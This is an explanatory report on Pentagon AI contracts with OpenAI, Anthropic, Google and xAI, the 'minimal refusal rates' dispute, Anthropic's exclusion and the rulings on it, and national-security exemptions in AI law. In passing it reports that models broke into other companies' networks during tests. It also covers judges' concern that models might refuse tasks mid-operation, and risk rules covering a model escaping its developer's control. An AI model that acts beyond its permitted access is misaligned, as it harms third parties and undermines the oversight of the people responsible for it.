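A prototype agreement can be worth much more than its first payment, because an exception lets the military award the production work that follows without competition. The Navy used this exception on the day of OpenAI's award, when it gave the consultancy Booz Allen a contract worth up to $96 million to install and maintain wireless networks for the Navy's civilian mariners. A lab whose prototype succeeds could also get a large order that its rivals cannot bid for.

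$2 million is trivial for companies of this size, so the labs presumably cared more about what the contracts might lead to. According to Biddle, the prototypes became the basis of the AI tools the Pentagon now uses on its classified networks.

### What the labs agreed to build

The Intercept brought its lawsuit with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit that has posted the files on its website. The files are the original agreements and later amendments, and the government blacked out large parts of them.

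All four labs agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Biddle lists intended applications including "warfighting", automated decision-making, logistics and military intelligence. All four contracts also provide for repeatedly refining the models to deal with problems in "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems".

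Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military uses of AI at the University of Cambridge, told Biddle that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing". She also thought the contracts cast doubt on the limits OpenAI and Anthropic later claimed to have set, because both had already agreed to work on autonomous systems.

Goodfriend is right that the labs accepted explicitly military work in 2025, but an autonomous system need not be a weapon. Drones that deliver blood to field hospitals are autonomous systems, as is software that repairs a hacked network without waiting for instructions. A lab could help with either while refusing to let its model choose whom to kill. The published wording does not show which kind of system the Pentagon had in mind, and any terms that would clarify this may be among those the government blacked out.

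*A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported in March that the Pentagon was using Anthropic's technology under the $200 million program to analyze imagery and other intelligence. This was separate from the arrangement with Palantir. OpenAI, Google and xAI were also in the program, but the Pentagon was not yet using their models on classified systems.

Project Maven analyzed imagery. By July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office was also making generative AI models available in Maven Smart System, the platform that grew out of that project, though the office did not specify in its announcement whose models these were.

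As the work went on, the Pentagon added to the list of what the labs had to deliver. The government withheld descriptions of the added items, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

### Information the Pentagon gives the labs

Each contract's section on information sharing covers material that a software supplier would not normally see. The Pentagon may give the labs test problems based on its own uses of AI, brief them on its operational missions and the threats it faces, and tell them its plans for adopting AI.

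The test problems are valuable because they let a lab measure how well its model does military work. For example, if the Pentagon supplied a thousand field reports and the conclusions experienced analysts drew from them, a lab could run its model on the reports, see where it goes wrong and train the next version to do better. A competitor without a contract would have to guess what analysts need.

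The briefings are meant to inform the "development / release of technologies". The word "release" suggests they could also affect civilian products. For example, if officers told a lab that a foreign army was planning cyberattacks with public chatbots, the lab might withhold a feature from all its customers. That could be sensible, but the customers would not learn why.

### Information and advice the labs give the Pentagon

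In return, the labs brief the Pentagon on how they expect the technology to develop, how well their models perform, and how people use the models or might soon use them. Some of this is ordinary customer service. In its announcement, OpenAI offered every government customer, including state and local ones, insight into what was coming next.

All four labs also agreed to give feedback on the Pentagon's plans for adopting frontier AI, so that it can deliver the technology on a scale that meets "the warfighter's needs". Google further agreed to "inform" the department's AI strategy, to brief officials in both classified and unclassified settings on the AI "tactics and techniques of adversaries", and to lead seminars on responsible AI.

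Engineers and policy experts from all four companies would also take part in tabletop exercises with the Pentagon, in which participants talk through a simulated situation and decide what they would do at each stage. Officers might learn that a model is less reliable than they assumed, and engineers might learn how little time an officer has to check its answers.

The advice on strategy involves a conflict of interest, since a company that sells frontier AI is unlikely to recommend buying less of it. Having four advisers helps with some decisions, because OpenAI has a reason to point it out if Google exaggerates what Gemini can do. But all four benefit if the Pentagon spends more on frontier models, so none of them is a good source of advice on whether a cheaper, simpler system would be enough.

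It is unclear how much influence this gave the labs. The clauses that Biddle describes provide for briefings and feedback, but they don't require the Pentagon to follow a lab's advice or a lab to change its model after a briefing. The documents also don't identify any decision that changed as a result. The Pentagon moved to exclude Anthropic in early 2026, less than a year after making it an adviser, which suggests that the influence had limits.

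The influence on the labs may be greater. The Pentagon's AI office said it wanted the awards to increase the companies' ability "to understand and address critical national security needs". A lab that receives military test problems, hears about military threats and trains its models for military customers will probably come to treat that work as a normal part of its business.

These terms made the labs defense suppliers and allowed some classified discussions. No clause in Biddle's account exempts a lab from any civilian law.

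### Labs forecasting the risks of their own models

The most contested clause commits the labs to "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises". They are supposed to predict what might go wrong with the next generation of models so that the Pentagon can prepare and "avoid strategic surprise". The contracts' stated justification is that frontier labs have advanced methods for forecasting risk and a clear view of future developments.

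Heidy Khlaaf, who criticized OpenAI's policy change in 2024 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, disputes that. She told Biddle that the labs' forecasts so far had offered little evidence and tended to emphasize risks that served the labs' interests, such as an AI arms race or speculative threats to human existence. She would prefer independent assessors. She called it a "subversion of democratic processes" to let labs decide which risks are acceptable when lives are at stake.

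A lab may be sincere and correct when it warns the Pentagon that its next model will be able to break into well-defended networks and that China will soon have something similar. But the lab also has an incentive to give this warning, because it gives the Pentagon a strong reason to buy the model. An officer who hears it has no easy way to tell how much of it to discount.

But the company training an unreleased model knows more about it than anyone else. An independent assessor with access could test the model, but would probably struggle to predict what a lab will be able to build next year. The Pentagon should therefore consult the labs, provided that it also consults someone else.

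The published wording does not fully support Khlaaf's stronger claim that the labs are taking over decisions about risk. The clause calls for forecasts but does not let a lab approve its own model. In Anthropic's case, the Pentagon and the cloud providers test each new version of Claude before deploying it on classified systems.

However, those tests may not be enough. In AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Khlaaf noted that experimental and research contracts might not require formal testing or risk assessment. She thought these checks were especially necessary because the Pentagon wanted to use the models on critical national-security problems, and because commercial models posed greater safety and security risks than those built for military use. If a prototype agreement allows the Pentagon to skip independent testing, the labs'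 own forecasts will matter much more than they should.

Khlaaf also questioned whether the labs were competent to give this advice, since OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during tests. The break-ins are evidence that the labs can't fully control their own experiments. But they also make some of the labs' warnings look less speculative, and the public knows about the break-ins partly because the labs reported them.

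### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

One of the released documents is a version of OpenAI's contract, labeled P00003, that expanded the original agreement. OpenAI's deliverables under it include testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". The document defines these as models that are designed for national-security uses and "have minimal refusal rates".

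A separate document, signed by OpenAI and the government on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed to P00003 that day. The Intercept had asked the Pentagon for only final, signed contracts, not drafts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft.

A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI for comment, the lawyer told the reporters to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to look into it. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, suggested that the document might be a draft but was unsure what it was or why the department had released it. He promised a full explanation but then stopped replying.

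Days later, the Justice Department lawyer said that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company had "never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'". He said the Pentagon proposed the wording in a draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said the phrase did not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. If the two sides had signed the wording on February 6 and replaced it later that month, Bliss's statement could still be true, but Evans's would be false.

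The Pentagon clearly wanted this wording, since OpenAI's own defense depends on the Pentagon having proposed it. Both sides signed a document called P00003, but nobody outside has been able to confirm that its text matches what The Intercept received. The signature is consistent with either account, because people often circulate drafts under the same number as the final version they sign.

The lawyer's retraction doesn't settle the matter either. When The Intercept called, OpenAI may have spotted a real mistake and alerted the Pentagon, or the Pentagon may have wanted to withdraw an embarrassing confirmation. Publishing the signed version of P00003 would resolve this, but neither side had done so when The Intercept reported the dispute. The February 27 version, which extended the agreement to classified networks, has the same heading about mission models, but the government blacked out everything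 under it.

Even if OpenAI signed the clause, its meaning would be uncertain. Khlaaf thought "minimal refusal" probably meant few safeguards or none. A milder interpretation is that the models would refuse less often when working with classified material, as Anthropic says Claude Gov does. OpenAI had offered custom models for national security on a limited basis since June 2025.

But the wording in the released document does not limit the lower refusal rate to classified documents or name any subject on which the model should still refuse. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help rank targets for drone strikes. A model with a "minimal" refusal rate might well comply, and that would not be a defect under the published part of the clause.

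## 2026: The demand for "any lawful use" and the exclusion of Anthropic

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The clause lets the government use a model for any legal purpose, without further limits set by the developer. Anthropic would not accept it without two exceptions, and less than eight weeks after the order, Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk.

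### The negotiations

Hegseth's directive turned a demand the Pentagon had already made of Anthropic into a general rule. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the two sides began discussing in fall 2025 how to put Claude on Genai.mil, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its usage restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system chooses and attacks targets without a human decision.

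Dario Amodei defended the two bans in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He wrote on January 15 that Anthropic had based the bans on its understanding of "how these particular models behave" and was not second-guessing the military's expertise. His practical concerns were that Claude was unreliable in autonomous warfare and might collect too much information about Americans.

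Anthropic also objected on principle, telling the court that dropping the bans would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". It never fully separated this objection from its concerns about reliability, but the difference matters to a customer. Better models can solve a reliability problem, and the Pentagon can test whether they have, while an objection of principle might last as long as the company does.

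The Pentagon's most specific complaint concerned a meeting on December 4, 2025. Michael later declared that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the bans. Anthropic was apparently offering some flexibility, but a military negotiator understandably heard a demand for a veto, because a ship's captain with drones minutes away cannot wait for a software supplier to answer the phone. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

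### Ultimatum, refusal and designation

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon's many other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses" or be designated a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security. He also said he might get Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires.

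Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. He had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

President Trump responded on social media the next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others that relied on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic and that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even in their civilian business. The government later conceded that no statute authorized such a ban.

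Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum afterwards, on March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, relying on two statutes. On the morning of March 4, the day Anthropic received notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract they were still negotiating and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks on February 27, the day of Hegseth's deadline. It accepted the term Anthropic had refused, which let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. But OpenAI said its contract ruled out using the models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, and that the contract protected these limits better than a usage policy could.

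The limits in OpenAI's published wording depended heavily on existing rules. The company's models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. The first version of the surveillance clause ruled out unconstrained monitoring of Americans' private information, consistent with listed authorities such as the Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. If these clauses prohibited only what was already illegal or against policy, they added little to the words "all lawful purposes".

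In a memo to his staff that day, Amodei called the safeguards OpenAI had agreed with the Pentagon "safety theater". The government later cited the memo in court as evidence of Anthropic's hostility, but the district court noted that nothing in the record suggested Hegseth had known of it when he signed the designation. The press report that disclosed the memo is dated March 4.

OpenAI revised the surveillance clause within days. The March text bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including by tracking them with personal data bought from commercial sources. The revision strengthened the clause. If a Pentagon office bought the phone locations of everyone at a protest and asked the model to identify the organizers, its lawyers would have had a fair argument that the February text allowed this, since the data was for sale, but would have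 a poor one under the March text. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies within the department, such as the NSA, would need a further contract change before they could use its services.

The word "intentionally" still leaves accidental collection uncovered. An analyst searching foreign communications may collect Americans' messages without meaning to, which is the kind of accident Anthropic had warned about.

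The revision also makes it harder to explain the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic by the content of the limits alone. In early March the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's ban on surveillance using purchased data while treating Anthropic's surveillance ban as intolerable. One plausible explanation is that OpenAI first accepted that the law sets the limits and then negotiated clarifications, whereas Anthropic wanted limits that would hold whatever the law allowed. That would fit Hegseth's public complaint, which was about who would have the final say.

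### Cloud, cleared staff and a blacked-out page

OpenAI has safeguards beyond the contract's wording. It supplies its models only through the cloud, keeps control of their safety mechanisms, and has engineers with security clearances working alongside the Pentagon. Cleared safety researchers are also involved.

The cloud requirement keeps OpenAI's models off the hardware inside a drone or missile, which must often work without a connection. As with Gemini, the models could still be used to select targets from a distant server.

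The embedded engineers' value for oversight depends on what they can see and what happens when they object. An engineer who helps officers set up the software might see how a unit uses it but have no right to read the unit's prompts, or might be able to read the prompts but have no power beyond reporting them to a manager. The contract's redacted section on system oversight may specify the engineers' access and authority.

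### If the law changes

OpenAI argued that its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules in force at signing, so later changes to those rules would not loosen the contract's limits. The published wording only partly supports this.

The weapons clause cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by its date, January 2023, which helps OpenAI's case. But the limit applies where law, regulation or policy "requires" human control, and in a long contract that present-tense verb would ordinarily be read as referring to the rules in force when somebody uses the model. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive without congressional approval. Even the 2023 version calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force but does not require a person to approve every strike.

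The original surveillance clause has a similar weakness. It names the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, but lawyers cite statutes by year of enactment and mean the text as amended, so later changes to the act would apply. The March addition is stronger because it describes the forbidden conduct itself. If Congress passed a law next year expressly allowing the military to buy Americans' location data, OpenAI could still point to a sentence prohibiting the Pentagon from using its models on such data. The Pentagon could reply that the sentence begins with a commitment to consistency with applicable law, and that the law had changed.

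A court could reasonably read the public text of OpenAI's contract in two ways. A clause stating that later changes in law or policy do not widen the permitted uses would settle the question, but OpenAI has not published one. Its assurance may rest on a part of the contract that remains secret.

### The agreements of May 1

The Pentagon soon had more suppliers for classified work. On May 1 it announced agreements with seven firms, then added Oracle a few hours later, so some accounts list seven firms and others eight. The final count of eight overstates the choice of frontier models, since Oracle joined as a cloud supplier.

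Anthropic was not among the eight. The contracts allowed "lawful operational use", so Hegseth's directive had evidently worked, at least in the headline terms. Without the contracts, it is impossible to judge whether any of the others obtained limits like those in OpenAI's March revision.

### Two statutes and two courts

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because Hegseth had acted under two statutes, and challenges under each are heard in different courts. Both statutes let the Pentagon exclude a supplier of information technology only if it finds that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. They define supply-chain risk differently, and the differences proved important.

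| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Advance notice to the supplier | None in the statute | Required, unless urgent national-security needs justify a delay |
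| Court | Federal district court, here in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Outcome | Struck down on August 27 | Upheld 2–1 on September 25 |

The courts diverged from the start. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the § 3252 designation on March 26, along with Trump's order to federal agencies and Hegseth's order to contractors. In Washington, three appeals judges refused on April 8 to suspend the § 4713 designation. They compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with judges managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon could therefore keep excluding Anthropic under § 4713 while the company was winning in San Francisco.

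### The San Francisco ruling

Lin's final ruling went against the government on almost everything. She read § 3252 as a law about covert acts and hacking. Lawfare recounts that Congress passed it after a foreign intelligence service used a USB drive to get malware into classified networks. Lin saw little resemblance between that attack and a supplier openly arguing over contract terms. The government argued that Anthropic's public hostility made later sabotage more likely, but Lin found nothing to support this inference, even with maximum deference to the Pentagon's expertise.

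The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Its regulations require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote the assessment of Anthropic while he was negotiating with the company. The statute requires the secretary to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered, but the identical letters Hegseth sent to six committees discussed none.

On the First Amendment, Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking publicly. Her best evidence was the timing. The Pentagon had worked under the two bans for about two years without recording a supply-chain concern, and it threatened a designation only after the dispute reached the press. Trump and Hegseth then posted at length attacking the company's "arrogance", rhetoric and ideology.

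The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. But its lawyers also said the Pentagon feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed. Signing the contract would not have removed that fear, so the refusal to sign does not fully explain the designation. At the hearing, Lin asked whether the government could end a contract purely to stop criticism of the president. The government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

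Lin also found a due-process violation, because Anthropic had no chance to respond before the penalties. Michael's memorandum rested largely on the belief that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model, a mistake the company could have quickly corrected.

Anthropic lost its separation-of-powers claim that Trump's order exceeded the president's authority. Lin also made clear that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude at any time, as long as it did so lawfully. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) said the government was likely to appeal.

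### The Washington ruling

The appeals court came to the opposite conclusion about the second designation. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, gave three main reasons. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude. Those restrictions had stopped the model more than once from doing what government users asked. And a recent dispute over whether Anthropic's terms permitted Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended".

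Katsas was worried that AI models could fail in the middle of a battle. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. This could happen even if Anthropic had no remote access, because a model could refuse a task as a result of training it received a year earlier.

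The majority also rejected both constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had promptly given Anthropic notice, reasons and a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion. On the speech claim, it found that Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing a contract term he considered essential, not for its support of AI regulation.

Refusals are a legitimate worry, but they are a weak reason to single out Anthropic. Every major lab trains its models to refuse some requests, and OpenAI kept control of its safety mechanisms in the contract it signed on February 27. If trained restrictions make a supplier a risk, most of the Pentagon's other AI suppliers are risks too. At least one of the refusals the government relied on came from the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had helped fix the problem.

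The overseas operation is better evidence of lost trust than of legal uncertainty. Michael's own memorandum called Claude's use there "clearly permitted" by the existing terms. The Pentagon therefore knew its rights but doubted that Anthropic would respect them. That doubt had some basis, because an executive had asked about the operation, but Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object.

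The statute's phrase "any person" plainly covers an American company that is not an adversary, and "manipulate" is broader than "subvert". On a literal reading, a developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks manipulates its design so as to deny some of its functions. But "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and judges often read a general term at the end of a list in light of the specific terms before it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when the statute's own words showed which threats Congress had in mind.

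CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) called the decision troubling because it widened the conduct that can count as a supply-chain risk and left contractors less certain of their position. CCIA, a technology trade association, had joined a brief supporting Anthropic, so its reaction is unsurprising. But its concern follows from the ruling, because a supplier that openly states a condition can no longer assume that it will lose only the contract.

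### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Her view was already fairly clear at the argument on May 19, when she sharply criticized Hegseth's decision, while Katsas and Rao concentrated on how unpredictable AI models are. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin gave that description so little weight because it fits every large language model.

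Katsas made the same point, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). He told the courtroom to forget the "crazy rhetoric" and the worry about a kill switch, because the Pentagon would still have an unpredictable model. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, emphasized trust more and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

In April, Henderson sat on the panel that refused to suspend the designation, and the docket shows no dissent from her. Refusing emergency relief was a smaller step than approving the designation, because the judges had not yet heard full argument. By September, the three judges had the complete record, and they split.

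### How far the rulings conflict

The two decisions are formally compatible because they concern different statutes. Lin's decision relied partly on the word "adversary", which does not appear in § 4713. A court could accept her reading of one law and Katsas's reading of the other.

The two courts' accounts of the government's motive are much harder to reconcile. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, after the same dispute with Anthropic. Lin found that he acted to punish speech, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that he acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term. Both motives may have played a part, in which case the legal question is whether he would have gone as far without the public criticism. Michael's email about being "very close" to a deal is awkward for the government because it suggests that the Pentagon still thought it could work with Anthropic a day after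 Hegseth had declared the opposite.

They also differ over notice. Section 4713 lets the Pentagon delay notice when the need is urgent, but Hegseth planned to keep using Claude for up to six months. That plan, which could leave Claude on classified networks until September, casts doubt on the claim of urgency. The Pentagon's best reply is that it needed time to replace a tool its forces were using in wartime, and that stopping new reliance on Claude could be urgent even if removing existing copies was not.

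### Taking Claude out of the Pentagon's systems

In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days. Bot Mutiny, summarizing the appeals court's opinion, dates the order to March 6, which puts the deadline at September 2. The order also covered defense contractors' work for the Pentagon.

Lin's March 26 injunction complicated the removal but did not stop it. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from switching suppliers, and the § 4713 designation remained in force throughout. Accounts of the contracts conflict. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon canceled them after the designation, but the government argued in San Francisco that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet ended. For the summer, the government's statement is probably more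 reliable, because the government was in a position to know and a false statement would have been easy to expose.

Claude was difficult to replace because none of the other three labs in the 2025 program had a model in classified use yet. Contractors had also built Claude into their own products and would have to rebuild and test them with another model. The May 1 agreements gave the Pentagon substitutes for Claude.

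The designation restricted contractors' ordinary business less than Hegseth's post had threatened. The Justice Department told Lin's court that contractors could still use Claude for civilian customers and other federal agencies, according to Mondaq. Section 3252 also did not prohibit them from using Claude under a general licence to write software for the Pentagon's national-security systems, although the Pentagon could separately forbid this. The finished systems could not contain Claude.

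Anthropic still lost business because of the threat. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defense. Anthropic estimated that all the measures together would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The estimate came from a party to the lawsuit, and the government pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue kept growing in the spring, although Lin had suspended most of the measures by then.

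In April Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities. According to press reports cited by Lin, the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was starting to use it. If the reports are right, one agency in the department was adopting Anthropic's newest model while the rest had orders to remove its older ones. The NSA may have judged Mythos too useful to forgo, but that is hard to reconcile with a sincere fear that Anthropic would poison its models.

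### The petition for rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing en banc, by all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit instead of a panel of three. The case was still open in mid-November, and the exclusion under § 4713 stands unless the court or the Pentagon changes it.

On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those cases show that the court is willing to reverse such panels, but they are weak evidence for a forecast without the number of similar petitions it turned down.

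A separate appeal of Lin's March injunction was on hold in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the government also appeals her final decision and loses, the two circuits will have reached opposite results on closely related facts, making Supreme Court review more likely.

### Who should set the limits

The best argument for the Pentagon's position is about accountability for the use of force. Voters can remove a president, Congress can withhold money and a court-martial can try an officer, but none of them has much power over a software executive whose product would not carry out an order. If a supplier's rules are stricter than the law, soldiers must work within limits that no elected body adopted, and the supplier and the commander may interpret those limits differently. The problem gets worse with more suppliers, since a headquarters that used models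 from eight companies might have to know eight definitions of mass surveillance before answering a simple intelligence request.

Thayer (2026) makes a reasonable version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He argues that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but should not keep control over lawful uses of a tool that military missions depend on. Thayer filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington, against 15 for Anthropic, including one from employees of OpenAI and Google. The imbalance reflects the technology industry's fears more than the law, and his argument should be judged on its merits.

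One answer is that a "lawful use" standard gives elected officials less control than it appears to. The executive branch's own lawyers usually decide what the law allows, often in secret, and the people under surveillance may never learn enough to challenge those decisions. Congress has not voted on whether the military should use AI to assemble purchased records into profiles of millions of Americans, so a supplier that refuses to help is overriding a lawyer's opinion about old statutes more than a decision by voters.

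Anthropic's best argument is a modest commercial one. A seller may decide what it will sell and for which uses, and a buyer who dislikes the conditions can go elsewhere. The seller may also know the product's failings better than anyone. An engine maker does not take command of the air force by refusing to certify an engine for combat aircraft. The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's two bans when it began using Claude and later asked to change the terms.

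This argument weakens as the customer becomes more dependent. The Pentagon estimated that it would need about six months to replace Claude, and a supplier that hard to replace has leverage that a boot maker lacks, especially during a war. A military that foresees this has good reason to insist on "any lawful use" before it builds on a model. It also has good reason to keep a second supplier ready, but the Pentagon had not done so for classified work by early 2026.

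Either principle would have allowed the two sides to part ways. The Pentagon could demand "any lawful use" and stop buying from a lab that declined, and Amodei had offered to help with the transition. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, observed that the Pentagon instead turned to a rarely used statute. The need for elected officials to control military force justifies ending the contract and, more debatably, keeping Claude out of contractors' military systems, but it does not justify forbidding the Army's boot supplier to use Claude at all.

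## Which civilian AI rules stop applying to national-security work

Most national-security exemptions from civilian AI rules apply to a system, a use or a particular disclosure, and rarely to a company. A lab can therefore have full legal duties for the chatbot it sells to the public and very few for the version it sells to the army. Anthropic's duties under civilian AI law hardly changed when it became a Pentagon supplier, and they stayed the same when the Pentagon excluded it.

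### The EU AI Act and the word "exclusively"

Article 2(3) of the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes." The exemption covers private companies as well as armies.

The exemption depends on what a system is for. If a company sells drone-spotting software only to the German army, the Act does not apply. If it also sells the software to airports, it must make the product comply, although the army's use stays exempt. If the police borrow the army-only version to watch for drones at a football match, the Act applies and the police become responsible for compliance.

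These rules come from a recital, an explanatory passage that guides courts but does not bind them by itself. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* also explains that the exemption exists because public international law is a more appropriate framework for military matters.

The boundary between national and public security is hard to draw in practice. The Act exempts an intelligence agency protecting national security but covers a police force protecting public security, even though both may follow the same suspect with the same software. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an analysis on the legal site Verfassungsblog, predicts that this difficulty will limit the exemption's effect and argues that the exemption conflicts with earlier EU case law. In 2020, for example, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU privacy law still covers telecom companies when a state orders them to hand over data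 for national security. A similar ruling on AI could narrow the exemption.

The AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models matter more to frontier labs. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, every provider must document its models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

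The defense exemption in Article 2(3) mentions AI systems but not models. Two other exemptions in Article 2, for scientific research and for testing before release, mention both, which suggests the defense exemption does not cover models. If so, Google has the same duties for the Gemini models it offers in Europe whether or not the Pentagon also uses them.

A European lab that built a model only for the French army could argue that the model was part of a military system exempt from the EU AI Act, and a court might agree. An American lab with a Pentagon-only model has a simpler argument, because the Act covers models placed on the EU market, and a model that runs only on American military networks is not on that market.

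The Commission's AI Office began enforcing these rules on August 2, 2026. But the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, start only on December 2, 2027, according to *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI* by Modulos, a compliance-software vendor. As of December 2026, the exemption mainly frees military systems from the Act's bans on harmful practices and from its transparency rules, such as the requirement that chatbots identify themselves. For example, an intelligence service could use a system for scoring people that the Act would bar a welfare office from using.

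### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention does not cover national defense at all. A state also does not have to apply it to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", although it is expected to follow international law, including human-rights law, and respect democratic institutions when carrying them out.

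This exemption is broader than the EU's because an activity only has to relate to national security, not serve it exclusively. However, the convention places duties on the states that ratify it, and those duties would apply to a lab only through national law. The United States signed the convention in 2024, but its signature alone does not bind it to these rules.

### California's three concessions

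California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents (Goodwin, 2025). The legislature found that some developers' voluntary reporting was too inconsistent to protect the public (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025).

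The law applies to anyone who has used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and it imposes its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Selling to the Pentagon does not remove a lab from that category, but the law makes three concessions for federal work.

SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A contract that does not mention incident reports creates no conflict, so the lab must still report incidents. But if a contract forbids the lab from telling anyone outside the Pentagon about a failure, the contract prevails.

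The weakness is that the lab and the Pentagon write the contract, so they could agree on a broad secrecy clause that California has no say in and might never see. But the clause would displace state law only where the two conflict, so a lab bound to secrecy about a military model would still have to report on its public one.

The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The definition excludes lawful federal government activity, so a lab must plan for its model escaping its control but not for deaths that a lawful American air strike might cause with the model's help.

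Developers may remove material from published documents to protect national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as national security allows, and keep the full version for five years.

SB 53 treats making a model available to a third party, such as the Pentagon, as deployment. A lab that trained a frontier model only for the government would therefore apparently have to publish a transparency report on it, perhaps heavily redacted, though a contract that made the model's existence secret would probably override that requirement.

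### New York and Colorado

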